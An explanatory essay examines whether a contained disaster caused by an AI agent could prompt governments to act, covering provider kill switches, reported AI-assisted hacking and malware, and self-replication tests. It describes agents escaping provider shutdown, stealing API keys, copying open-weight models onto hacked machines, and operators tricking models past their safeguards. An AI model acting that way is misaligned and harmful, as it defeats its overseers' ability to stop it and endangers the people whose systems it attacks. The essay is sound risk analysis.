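# Fire alarms for AI: could a contained agent disaster move governments before a catastrophe?

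## What is the fire alarm argument about AI agents?

The fire alarm argument about AI agents is that an artificial intelligence (AI) system acting on its own may cause a disaster bad enough to frighten governments into action, yet limited enough that people survive it and shut the system down. It dates from the spring of 2023, when hobbyists began building such systems on language models rented over the internet. On this argument, there is reason for hope with rented models because the company that supplies the model can cut the system off. There is much less reason for hope with systems that run on models anyone can download, because no company can cut those off.

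Nobody could test any of this in 2023, when these systems could do a little market research and not much else. A first real case came in 2026, when agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* (Newport, 2026) describes many hundreds of model loops running at once.

### Rented models and downloaded models

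A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. By itself, it only replies when a person types something. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or an email account, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a research paper, distinguishes agents from other software in two ways. Agents act directly on the world, for instance on a flight-booking site, while a chatbot interacts only with its user. They can also work from a vague instruction, unlike a conventional program, such as one that sorts a list, which does one exactly specified thing.

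Auto-GPT made the idea of AI agents popular. Toran Bruce Richards, whom Fortune (2023) describes as the Edinburgh-based founder of the company Significant Gravitas, released it in late March 2023. According to VentureBeat, it repeatedly called GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, in a loop. Auto-GPT had GPT-4 break a user's goal into tasks and rank them. It then carried out the top task with a browser or another plug-in, stored the result in a memory outside the model, and prompted GPT-4 for tasks to add to the list before repeating the cycle. A venture capitalist made a similar program, BabyAGI, in a few days, with GPT-4 writing the code.

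GPT-4 ran on OpenAI's machines, not on the hobbyist's computer. In each turn of the loop, the script sent OpenAI text and a key that identified the account, and got text back. This arrangement is called API access (from "application programming interface"), and the company that runs the model and sells the access is the provider. A provider can revoke a key, which leaves the script running but without a model to choose its next step. Participants in the 2023 debate called this power to halt an agent by cutting off its model the stop button. The user could also end the program by pressing Ctrl and C, but that helped only if somebody was watching. Auto-GPT had a "continuous mode" that ran without the user's approval of each step, and its developers warned that in this mode it might run forever or do things the user would never have authorised.

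People can also run a model themselves instead of renting access to one. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private, but other developers published theirs. Models with published weights are called open-weight models, though writers in 2023 mostly called them "open-source". The programmer Simon Willison wrote in April 2023 that until recently people could use language models only through OpenAI or similar organizations, but that they could now run an open one on a laptop. He also suspected that many jobs did not need the best model, because a weaker one with tools could look things up or run a calculator. If he was right, someone who wanted to build an agent could already do so without a provider.

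The blogger Zvi, in *On AutoGPT*, looked for things Auto-GPT had accomplished and found almost nothing. Some users liked it for market research, but otherwise it got distracted, went in circles or left work half done. Someone still set up ChaosGPT, a copy of Auto-GPT with the goal of destroying humanity. It got nowhere, but people had asked AI safety researchers for years why a machine would ever want to do such a thing, and ChaosGPT showed that somebody would tell it to. By mid-April 2023, then, the public had agents, at least one of them had a murderous goal, and none was competent enough to hurt anybody. This raised the question of what would happen as agents improved, and whether the first serious accident would come early enough to serve as a warning.

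### Smoke in the waiting room

The phrase "fire alarm" entered the AI debate in a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue at length that advanced AI could kill everyone. He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They gave students a questionnaire to fill out and then let smoke into the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. When three students sat together, nobody reported it in five of the eight groups, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. When a student sat with two actors told to look unconcerned, the student reported it only 10% of the time.

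If each student in a group of three had been as likely to speak up as a student alone, at least one would have spoken up in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³). In fact, someone spoke up in only three of the eight groups, or 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The usual explanation is what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to be seen panicking over nothing, so each person stays outwardly calm while glancing at the others, sees that they look calm too, and takes this as evidence that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky's point was that a fire alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. This is why people leave when an alarm rings but sit still when smoke comes from under a door, even though smoke is better evidence of a fire because most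 alarms are false.

He then claimed that there will be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. There will be signs, but people will always be able to dispute them. Those closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he was overseeing one. People also discount milestones once they are reached. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers mostly concluded that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Leading researchers said some signs would persuade them, such as seeing for themselves how to build AGI with the tools they had, but Yudkowsky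 thought these signs would arrive at about the same time as AGI itself.

Yudkowsky, though, was writing about progress, and the signal he despaired of getting was one that AGI is close. One can accept everything in his essay about chess and chain reactions and still hope that an accident would work as an alarm where a milestone cannot. A hospital whose computers have stopped working is harder to explain away than a test score. I think this is the best reply to Yudkowsky that the fire alarm argument offers, and it is a fairly strong one, but it does not refute him. After an accident, officials can still dispute whether an AI caused it, whether it was a fluke, and whether anything worse is coming, and each of them will be watching how the others react. People also obey a fire bell partly because schools have drilled them to do so since childhood, and few people would have habits like that when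 the first big AI accident happened.

People often use a second term, "warning shot", in place of "fire alarm", but the terms differ. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry on a reference site run by specialists and volunteers, traces the term in AI safety writing to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. The entry defines a warning shot as an AI-caused event that greatly increases concern about the risk of extinction. Its example is a human-level AI system that tries and fails to take over a data center. According to the entry, usage varies. Some people count any alarming event, including an escape attempt caught before it did harm, while others reserve the term for events with mass deaths.

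The definition counts an event as a warning shot only if it has raised concern. This makes an unheeded warning shot nearly a contradiction, and makes the claim that warning shots worry people true by definition. It is better to use "warning shot" for a dangerous but survivable event that points to a worse one, and "fire alarm" for an incident that makes it socially acceptable for governments to act on the danger at once. A warning shot then becomes a fire alarm only if people respond to it, and AISafety.info itself leaves open whether they would.

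### The comment of 2023

The idea that AI scares might be useful was already circulating when Auto-GPT appeared. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who had earlier studied cognitive biases, described it in *AI scares and changing public beliefs* (2023), where he admitted to looking forward to the next scare. He was writing about Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot whose hostile behavior toward users had caused an uproar in the press. Herd had noticed two skeptics change their views afterward. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still doubted that language models were intelligent but had become more worried about how hastily companies released them. Russ Roberts, who hosts an economics podcast with a fairly conservative audience, seemed to Herd to be largely won over. Two people are a small sample, and Herd said he had not done a systematic review.

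Herd welcomed scares more than the other writers did, but he did not think a scare would be enough on its own. He worried that the opportunity would be wasted, and cited climate change, on which half of the American public grew more skeptical as the evidence and the experts converged. He attributed this to motivated reasoning and the social rewards for believing what one's friends believe. Beliefs about AI did not yet follow party lines, and he wanted advocates to use the time before they did, with more humility and less hectoring than came naturally to them.

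Herd's next post on the subject, *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, appeared in the first half of April 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. ("LLM" means large language model, and "agentized" was his own coinage.) He wrote it hurriedly and in some alarm, listing ten reasons why programs like Auto-GPT mattered. They had been far easier to build than he had expected, and anyone could start one for any purpose. They would improve with every new model and every improvement to the loop around it. He thought the internet would be full of them within a year, which turned out to be too soon. He also saw an advantage, which was that they took their goals in English and reasoned in English that people could read. He predicted that seeing agents think would change public opinion.

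The fire alarm argument comes from a comment of a few paragraphs that a reader left under this post and under another LessWrong thread about Auto-GPT. The commenter imagined "AutoGPT-N", some future version of Auto-GPT or a similar project, which hacks into a cluster of supercomputers in pursuit of some other goal, or writes emails that trick IT workers into letting it in. It might then do something scarier, such as obtaining more API keys and starting copies of itself. OpenAI would then ban it from the API, and the agent and all its copies would stop, because they depend on OpenAI's model for all their reasoning. The commenter argued that such an agent could not kill everyone without first defeating OpenAI. Almost everybody would survive the disaster, but it would scare the public badly, and the commenter expected nations to respond with treaties against training larger models.

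If the agent runs on a model whose weights anyone can download, the commenter feared, it may be too late to stop it by the time it does something frightening enough to make governments act. No single company can shut it down, and it can keep starting copies of itself while staying hidden.

The comment ends with a disclaimer that its author did not want a disaster and did not think one would be good. The one possible good the author saw was that the *first* major disaster from agents of this type seemed likely to leave humanity alive.

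The claim is therefore comparative: if a disaster has to come from some kind of AI agent, an agent that depends on an API is a better first source than one that does not. This does not imply that such a disaster is likely, or that the world is better off because hobbyists build agents. Establishing the second point would require weighing the alarm against the damage and against whatever the hobbyists teach everyone else about building stronger agents. The commenter introduced the idea with "maybe one upside", which is about as much as the argument supports.

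One reply asked whether anyone could tell that an instance of AutoGPT had been the culprit. Herd seems to have replied that he first thought of the scare value, but then decided it mattered more that agents of this kind might be easier to keep under control. Elsewhere in the thread, people discussed whether the law should ban things like ChaosGPT. One reader answered that a ban would come only after something bad had happened, because until then any politician who proposed one would be mocked on late-night television. On this account, politicians fail to act for the same reason as the people in the smoke-filled room, who are afraid of looking foolish.

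Zvi reached a similar conclusion in the same weeks from a different premise. He took it as given that people would turn language models into agents, since they were already doing so as fast as they could. He argued that it was better to do this while the models were weak. If everyone held back, the models would keep improving until somebody turned a very strong one into an agent, and the world would face a highly capable agent without any practice on weaker ones. He called this an agent overhang. If people started early, agents would become dangerous gradually, with "fire alarms" and chances to correct errors along the way.

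The two arguments usually appear together, but they rely on different facts. Zvi's relies on the agent being weak, so its safety margin shrinks with every new model, whoever holds the weights. The commenter's relies on the provider controlling the model, which could in principle continue even if agents became much more capable, as long as the agent cannot get hold of the weights or switch to another model. Only Zvi's argument therefore covers a weak agent on an open-weight model, and only the commenter's covers a very strong agent on a rented one.

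### Five links

For the commenter's story to end well, five things have to go right in turn.

1. An AI agent causes a serious disaster before any AI system causes a catastrophe, meaning a disaster from which humanity cannot recover.
2. Somebody is able to stop the agent while the damage is still limited.
3. Investigators establish that an AI agent did it, and find out which model and which operator were behind it. This is attribution.
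4. Governments act.
5. What the governments do is adequate to the larger danger, and they do it in time.

The comment argues for these points unevenly. Nearly all of its reasoning concerns the power to stop the agent. It mostly takes it as plausible that a disaster would come first, which one could doubt from either side. A skeptic in the same thread took Auto-GPT's poor performance as evidence that wiring language models together would never produce a dangerous agent. In that case, this type of agent would give no alarm because it would cause no disaster. Attribution comes up only when somebody asks about it. On governments, the commenter merely predicts that the public "freaks out" and that treaties follow. Herd's observations support this a little, but they concern what two commentators came to believe rather than any government action.

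In the scenario, the harm comes from an existing model running in a loop that a hobbyist built around it, but the predicted response is a ban on training larger models. A government might be more likely to require licences for agents or identity checks for API keys instead. Those measures could be sensible, but they would do little about a future model that is dangerous in ways the first one was not, which is the danger the commenter wanted an alarm for.

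Putting numbers on the links shows how quickly a chain like this loses strength. Suppose each one has a probability of 0.8, given that the links before it have held. Then the whole chain has a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

The 0.8 is made up, and nobody has measured any of these probabilities. But it shows how five steps that are each likely can form a chain that is unlikely to hold. At 0.8 per step, the chance that all five happen is about one in three. Each step would need a probability of about 0.87 to bring that chance to even odds. If four steps are at 0.8 and one is at 0.5, the chance drops to about 0.20.

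The phrase "given that the links before it have held" matters here, because the links are not independent, and anyone who estimates each of them separately and then multiplies will get the wrong answer. The worst of the tangles is between stopping the agent and moving governments, since both depend on how severe the disaster is. A small incident is easy to stop and easy to ignore. A terrible one gets the attention of every government on earth and may be beyond anyone's power to stop. Suppose, again with invented figures, that mild and severe disasters are equally likely:

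| Kind of disaster | Chance that someone stops it | Chance that governments would act | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Severe | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Average of the two | 0.725 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

The true figure in this example is 0.32, lower than the 0.40 given by multiplying the two averages, 0.725 and 0.55, because disasters that frighten governments are more likely than others to escape containment. The fire alarm argument needs an event in a middle band, both frightening and containable, and the width of that band may matter more than any single link in the argument. A stop button that works very well could also keep an incident from serving as an alarm. If OpenAI ended the incident within an hour by revoking a key, many people would conclude that the safeguards had worked and no legislation was needed.

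Other dependencies help the argument. The provider's records of who called the model, and what the model sent back, help to find the account to ban and to prove afterwards that an agent was responsible. If, because of those records, stopping the agent and attributing the disaster either both succeeded or both failed, they would count as one link, and the chain of 0.8s would come to 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. An agent on a downloaded model leaves no such records with any provider, so it would be harder both to stop and to trace.

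The commenter can defend the comparative claim, that an API-bound agent is the better first source of disaster, without showing that the full chain holds. The API-bound agent only has to do better on stopping, and perhaps on attribution, with the other links equal. Suppose the chance of stopping an agent is 0.8 when it depends on an API and 0.4 when it does not, and every other link is 0.8. The whole chain then has a probability of 0.33 for the API-bound agent and 0.16 for the other. If the chance that governments act falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the API-bound agent is still twice as good a source of alarm, but the probabilities are only 0.04 and 0.02. So the commenter could be right about stop buttons, and the point could still matter very little if governments usually fail to act.

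The scenario could also be wrong to assume that an agent can no longer operate once it loses access to OpenAI. That was a reasonable assumption in 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of any model a hobbyist could download. But revoking a key only cuts off access to one company's model, and an agent that has had time to steal keys for another company's model, or to set itself up on an open one, can keep running.

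## Can one company stop an agent that runs on its model?

A company can quickly block an agent from using its model once it decides to, but finding the agent can take weeks. A ban also does not undo what the agent has already done or stop its operator from renting a different model.

### Where the button is

An agent on a rented model must send the provider a request for every decision, and the provider's servers check the agent's key before they run the model. Once the provider revokes the key, these requests fail, and every copy of the agent that uses the same key stops at the same time.

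A provider can also act more narrowly or more broadly than this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to check requests and block the ones that look dangerous. It can also ban an account with all its keys, or withdraw a model from every customer. Broader measures are more likely to catch all the agent's copies, but they also cut off more people who have done nothing wrong.

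In 2023 a reader of one of the LessWrong threads wrote a kill switch for Auto-GPT's own code, and another reader pointed out that a capable agent might notice the switch and remove it. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) quotes a similar warning from the research firm IDC that any model can get around controls placed in its own context, meaning the text it works from. The provider's switch sits on computers that the agent does not control, so an agent would have to break into the provider to disable it.

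### What a ban leaves behind

A ban has no effect on software that an agent has already installed on somebody else's computer, because that software runs without the model. A ban also doesn't bring back stolen files or make stolen passwords useless. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, has several examples. A French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and left a back door on one victim's website. In another case, criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology company and published it online to press the company to pay.

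An operator who is cut off can also come back or switch to another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban and used it to write prompts that seemed meant for other video models. OpenAI's 2026 report of the same title adds that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work. Some groups steal access instead of buying it. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who obtained keys for several providers' models from a single AI company and switched to those from his own keys.

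These operators were people, whereas the commenter imagined an agent doing things its user never asked for. Such an agent would have to find its next key or model without help, and its user might be glad to see it stopped. In that respect, the cases of 2025 and 2026 are a harder test of whether a company can stop an agent than the scenario is. But the difference should not reassure anyone much, because the scenario already has the agent obtaining more API keys, and an agent that can break into companies will sometimes find keys there.

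### Malware that needs a key

The stop button works best against a type of malicious program that security researchers described in 2025. Unlike ordinary malware, which carries all its instructions, this type uses a language model to write some of them while it runs, so it has to carry an API key. Alex Delamotte and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, looked for such programs by searching for API keys in a year of files on VirusTotal, a service to which people submit suspicious software. *LABScon25 Replay* reports that they found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys.

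*Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* (Paganini, 2025) reports that most of those files were harmless programs whose developers had carelessly left a key inside. One of the others, MalTerminal, called GPT-4 to write ransomware on demand and may be the earliest malware of this type. The researchers found no sign that anyone had used it on a victim. A program like MalTerminal is fragile because it can't produce new code once someone revokes its key.

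Two more programs in the same research show when this is possible. PromptLock runs an open-weight OpenAI model locally, so no provider can cut it off. LameHug also uses an open-weight model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, but reaches it through Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face can cut it off. Whether a company can stop a program therefore depends on who runs the model, even when the weights are public.

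Malware developers have begun to plan for having their model access revoked. In 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that used Google's Gemini model and was still being tested. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a later program, PROMPTSPY, whose operators can replace its Gemini key remotely. Google disabled that operation's assets too, but when operators can replace a key this way, a company that revokes one must then look for the next.

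Malware that uses AI was still rare outside laboratories when researchers last measured it. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples connected with AI and found only 12 on customers' machines. The data from those machines end in June 2025, which is old for this field. In most of the 12, AI had helped someone write or deliver the malware but played no part once it was running. A company can't stop malware of that kind by cutting off access to its model, even if the model wrote all the code.

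### The delay

The time from an agent's first harmful act to its last decision is a sum of four parts:

T = t(detect) + t(attribute) + t(decide) + t(revoke).

To stop an agent, the provider has to notice that something is wrong, identify the accounts behind it, decide to act, and cut them off. Harm accumulates during all four steps. If the agent does damage at a steady rate h and the steps take a total time T, the harm is h × T, and saving an hour on any step prevents the same amount. If the agent copies itself and the damage per day doubles daily, the total after T days is proportional to 2ᵀ − 1. Ten days then give 1,023 units of harm and eleven days give 2,047, so delaying one more day adds slightly more harm than all the previous days combined.

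Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an operation by a group that it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, but Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes on review.

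After detecting the campaign, Anthropic took roughly ten days to map it, banning accounts as it identified them. The first ban came before the investigation ended, so the last three terms of the sum overlapped.

Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so nobody outside the company can calculate the whole delay. The campaign must have been running for some time. The operators had deceived Claude into treating the work as legitimate security testing, and Anthropic says this kept them unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign. Only their sustained activity exposed them, which suggests that a smaller or slower operation would have lasted longer. There is also evidence that the group passed its access to some victims on to other teams. If so, those teams could have continued after every Claude account was gone.

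Anthropic's 2026 report has cases with longer delays. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen API key for about three weeks, and the activist who attacked European parties ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. The fastest break-ins in the report took two to three hours, so an agent can work much faster than an investigation. Three weeks is long enough for 168 three-hour break-ins, though the criminals did far less with the stolen key. Anthropic mentions that they compromised a French retail chain, probed another company and continued an attack on a nonprofit.

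Providers often cut off accounts. Anthropic counted 832 that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or about 16 a week. Automated safeguards and investigators found them, but nobody knows how many similar accounts both missed. Outsiders sometimes notice misuse first. Anthropic began investigating one Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who study the Wagner Group. A company can even be slow to detect what its own agents are doing, as OpenAI was in July 2026.

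### Could anyone tell it was an agent?

The model's provider can often stop such an agent if it checks for one. Anthropic inferred that Claude was working largely alone in the 2025 campaign because requests arrived several per second, faster than a person could type, and because far more data went in than text came out. It could also link the requests to accounts. If the agent uses a stolen API key, however, the account belongs to the victim, so the records lead first to an innocent company.

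The victims are in a much worse position, since they see only what happened to their own machines. Google's investigators had this problem in 2026, when they found criminals preparing to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. The style of the criminals' code, including an invented severity score, gave the investigators high confidence that an AI model had helped. They did not think the model was Gemini, and did not name another. The name of an AI service can also mislead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes Xanthorox, which its sellers presented as their own AI, although it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini.

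Someone can usually detect the agent, but it may be only a single company, since each company sees only its own traffic. Anthropic says this about its view of Claude. That is enough to stop the agent, because the company that can see it can also cut it off. It is a weaker basis for a fire alarm, because the public would have to learn from the provider that its own product had caused the disaster.

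### The provider's reasons to hesitate

A provider loses almost nothing by banning one criminal's account. If the agent is using a stolen API key, the provider has to cut off a paying customer who did nothing wrong, perhaps in the middle of a working day. Withdrawing a whole model can cut off hundreds of millions of people. The closer an incident comes to being a disaster, the more likely the provider is to need one of the more disruptive options.

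Looking for misuse can also strain a company's relationships with customers. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around its safeguards. It admitted that this policy hurt its relationships with customers. It also set the model's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and users complained. A company under more commercial pressure could avoid these problems by looking less hard for misuse, and it would then have fewer incidents to report.

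Fear of blame can also discourage a company from disclosing an incident. When Anthropic published the espionage case, it felt obliged to explain why it goes on releasing models that people can misuse on such a scale. Its answer was that defenders need the same abilities. A provider that bans an account and keeps quiet avoids the question, but then nobody is warned. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026, and Mawson quotes him as saying that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models should be legally accountable. The threat of legal penalties gives a company a strong reason to stop an agent quickly, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to want as little as possible in writing about what the agent did. A duty to report incidents would deal with that reluctance better than liability alone.

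### When the government presses the button

Sometimes the government makes the decision. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners working on cyber defense. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., it received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the letter forbade access by any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone and announced this the same day. Deciding and revoking, the last two terms of the delay, took only hours.

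The government imposed the controls without a disaster having occurred. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous, but trained a new classifier that blocked the method in over 99% of cases. On June 26 the government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to both models on July 1, after 19 days.

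The legal basis was new and may not last. Commerce treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that Congress was still considering a bill to let it regulate such use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

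The episode removes one doubt about the 2023 scenario, because it shows that a government can overrule a reluctant provider within a day. But the order was crude, since it shut down two models for all their users, while stopping an agent would require finding a few accounts among millions. It also bound only one company. The government separately asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. An American order of this kind would have no direct force over a Chinese provider.

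### One button among many

The 2023 scenario had a single provider. If several companies sell models that are good enough, the agent stops only when the slowest of them has cut it off. Suppose each provider independently has a 0.9 chance of acting in time. The chance that all of them do is 0.9³, or about 0.73, with three providers and about 0.59 with five. Providers can improve these odds by warning each other, and Anthropic says that it shares what it learns with other companies where appropriate. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, summarizing a Google report, states that market prices for stolen access credentials more than doubled in 2026. This suggests that many operators are still looking for a way in, though part of the rise could also be due to bans making working keys scarcer.

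The effect of one company's ban depends on what the agent needs from the model. When Anthropic tested the task that had alarmed the government, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Withdrawing Fable 5 would only have inconvenienced an agent doing that task, since it could have switched to another model. But Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model. If so, an agent that depended on this advantage would have had no equally good replacement. The Russian-speaking criminal who stole several providers' keys also tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed.

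The 2023 claim therefore still holds for each dangerous ability that an agent gets from a model only one company has, until a second company starts selling that ability.

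## Would agents built on openly released models escape the alarm?

The stop button in the 2023 argument wouldn't work on an agent built on an openly released model. People may still be able to stop the agent, because somebody owns the computers it runs on, and the strongest open models need expensive ones. The best open models also trail the best closed ones by several months, so a closed model will probably cause the first serious scare.

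### What a developer gives up

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor its use, repair its safeguards, ban users or withdraw it. People can copy and share the weights, and run the model on private computers where nobody else sees what it is doing.

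The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. Someone who holds the weights can often undo this training easily, and recent open models have had little of it to undo. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, refused none of the risky cyber and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested its successor in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but British and American government testers had a similar experience with Kimi K3, an open model from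 another Chinese company, Moonshot. It helped them with attacks without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Suppose that AutoGPT-N, the imaginary agent of the 2023 comment, runs on GLM-5.3 when it breaks into the supercomputers. Even if investigators identify the model, Z.ai cannot help them, because it has no connection to the running copy. Better safeguards in the next version won't help either. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs points out that AI companies can put classifiers in front of the models they run, but nobody can add them to copies that people have already downloaded. If the agent has started ten copies of itself in different places, shutting down nine of them achieves little.

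This argument is incomplete, because an agent on a downloaded model still stops when somebody turns off the computer. To keep running, it needs either an owner who wants it to continue or a way to move to computers whose owners don't know it is there. ChaosGPT showed in 2023 that some owners would be willing. Researchers can test whether an agent could move by itself.

### Tests of self-replication

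AISI's RepliBench tests the skills an agent needs for self-replication. The agent has to obtain money and computing power, copy itself onto the new machines, and keep its access to them. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 were good at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and stay there. The success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The tests took place in simplified environments, and AISI had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unless someone told it to. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's view that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

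Other researchers tested the whole process at once. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reported some successes even with models small enough to run on a personal computer, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights file). But the model already had access to the machine it was copying itself to.

The nonprofit Palisade Research removed this advantage in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent had to find a flaw in a web application, use it to steal login details, and set up a working copy of a model on the compromised machine. The copy could then attack the next machine. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33% of attempts, and a larger Qwen model succeeded in 6 to 19%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%. A year earlier, the best Anthropic model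 had managed 6%, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The researchers had built the flaws into the targets and told the models to replicate, so these figures apply to agents instructed to attack badly defended machines.

The 81% figure is for Claude copying Qwen, an open model, because Anthropic keeps Claude's own weights private. So an agent running on a rented model installed one running on a downloaded model, which would keep running after Anthropic revoked the first agent's key. The second agent would be weaker and, on Palisade's figures, worse at making further copies. But the 2023 comment assumed that a rented agent and all its copies would stop together, and that is now true only if the provider acts before the agent has installed an open model somewhere.

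### The owners of the hardware

A skeptic in the 2023 debate thought that language models would never run on hijacked computers because their weights were huge, moving the weights would leave records in network logs, and running the models cost so much that only a well-funded institution could do it. This is still a good objection for the strongest models. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they need 2,800 gigabytes of memory, or 35 AI chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. Few people have that many chips at home, so an agent using such a model must usually rent them or break into a data center.

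The company that owns the chips can switch them off, which gives it a partial stop button. The United States and Chinese governments also have authority over most of the places where a very large model could run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

The button is only partial because the owner may not know when to press it. A host that runs an open model for its customers can look for misuse much as OpenAI can. A host that rents out bare machines sees only an account, a payment and how busy the chips are, and these look much the same whether the customer is running a shop's help desk or breaking into a company's network. The size of the bill may not attract attention either. AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network that it estimated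 would take a human expert about 20 hours. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

Moving the weights leaves traces. The file in Palisade's experiment was about 119 gigabytes, which takes 16 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Kimi K3's weights would take more than six hours. Experts who spoke to Live Science thought that transfers of this size would stand out on a monitored company network, but an agent can look for a network that nobody monitors. It can also have each new machine download the weights from a public site instead of sending them from victim to victim. Those downloads look more ordinary, although the site would have a record of them and could block them.

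### Small models on cheap devices

All of this assumes a large model, and small ones are the harder case. Anthropic published experiments on small models in October 2026. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each, or $825 in total. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the model, but together they ran it slowly.

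A second experiment tested whether a model could spread. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put an AI worm (a malicious program that copies itself from computer to computer) on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model working on each. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials, and no other open model in the test completed every step. The smaller models could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

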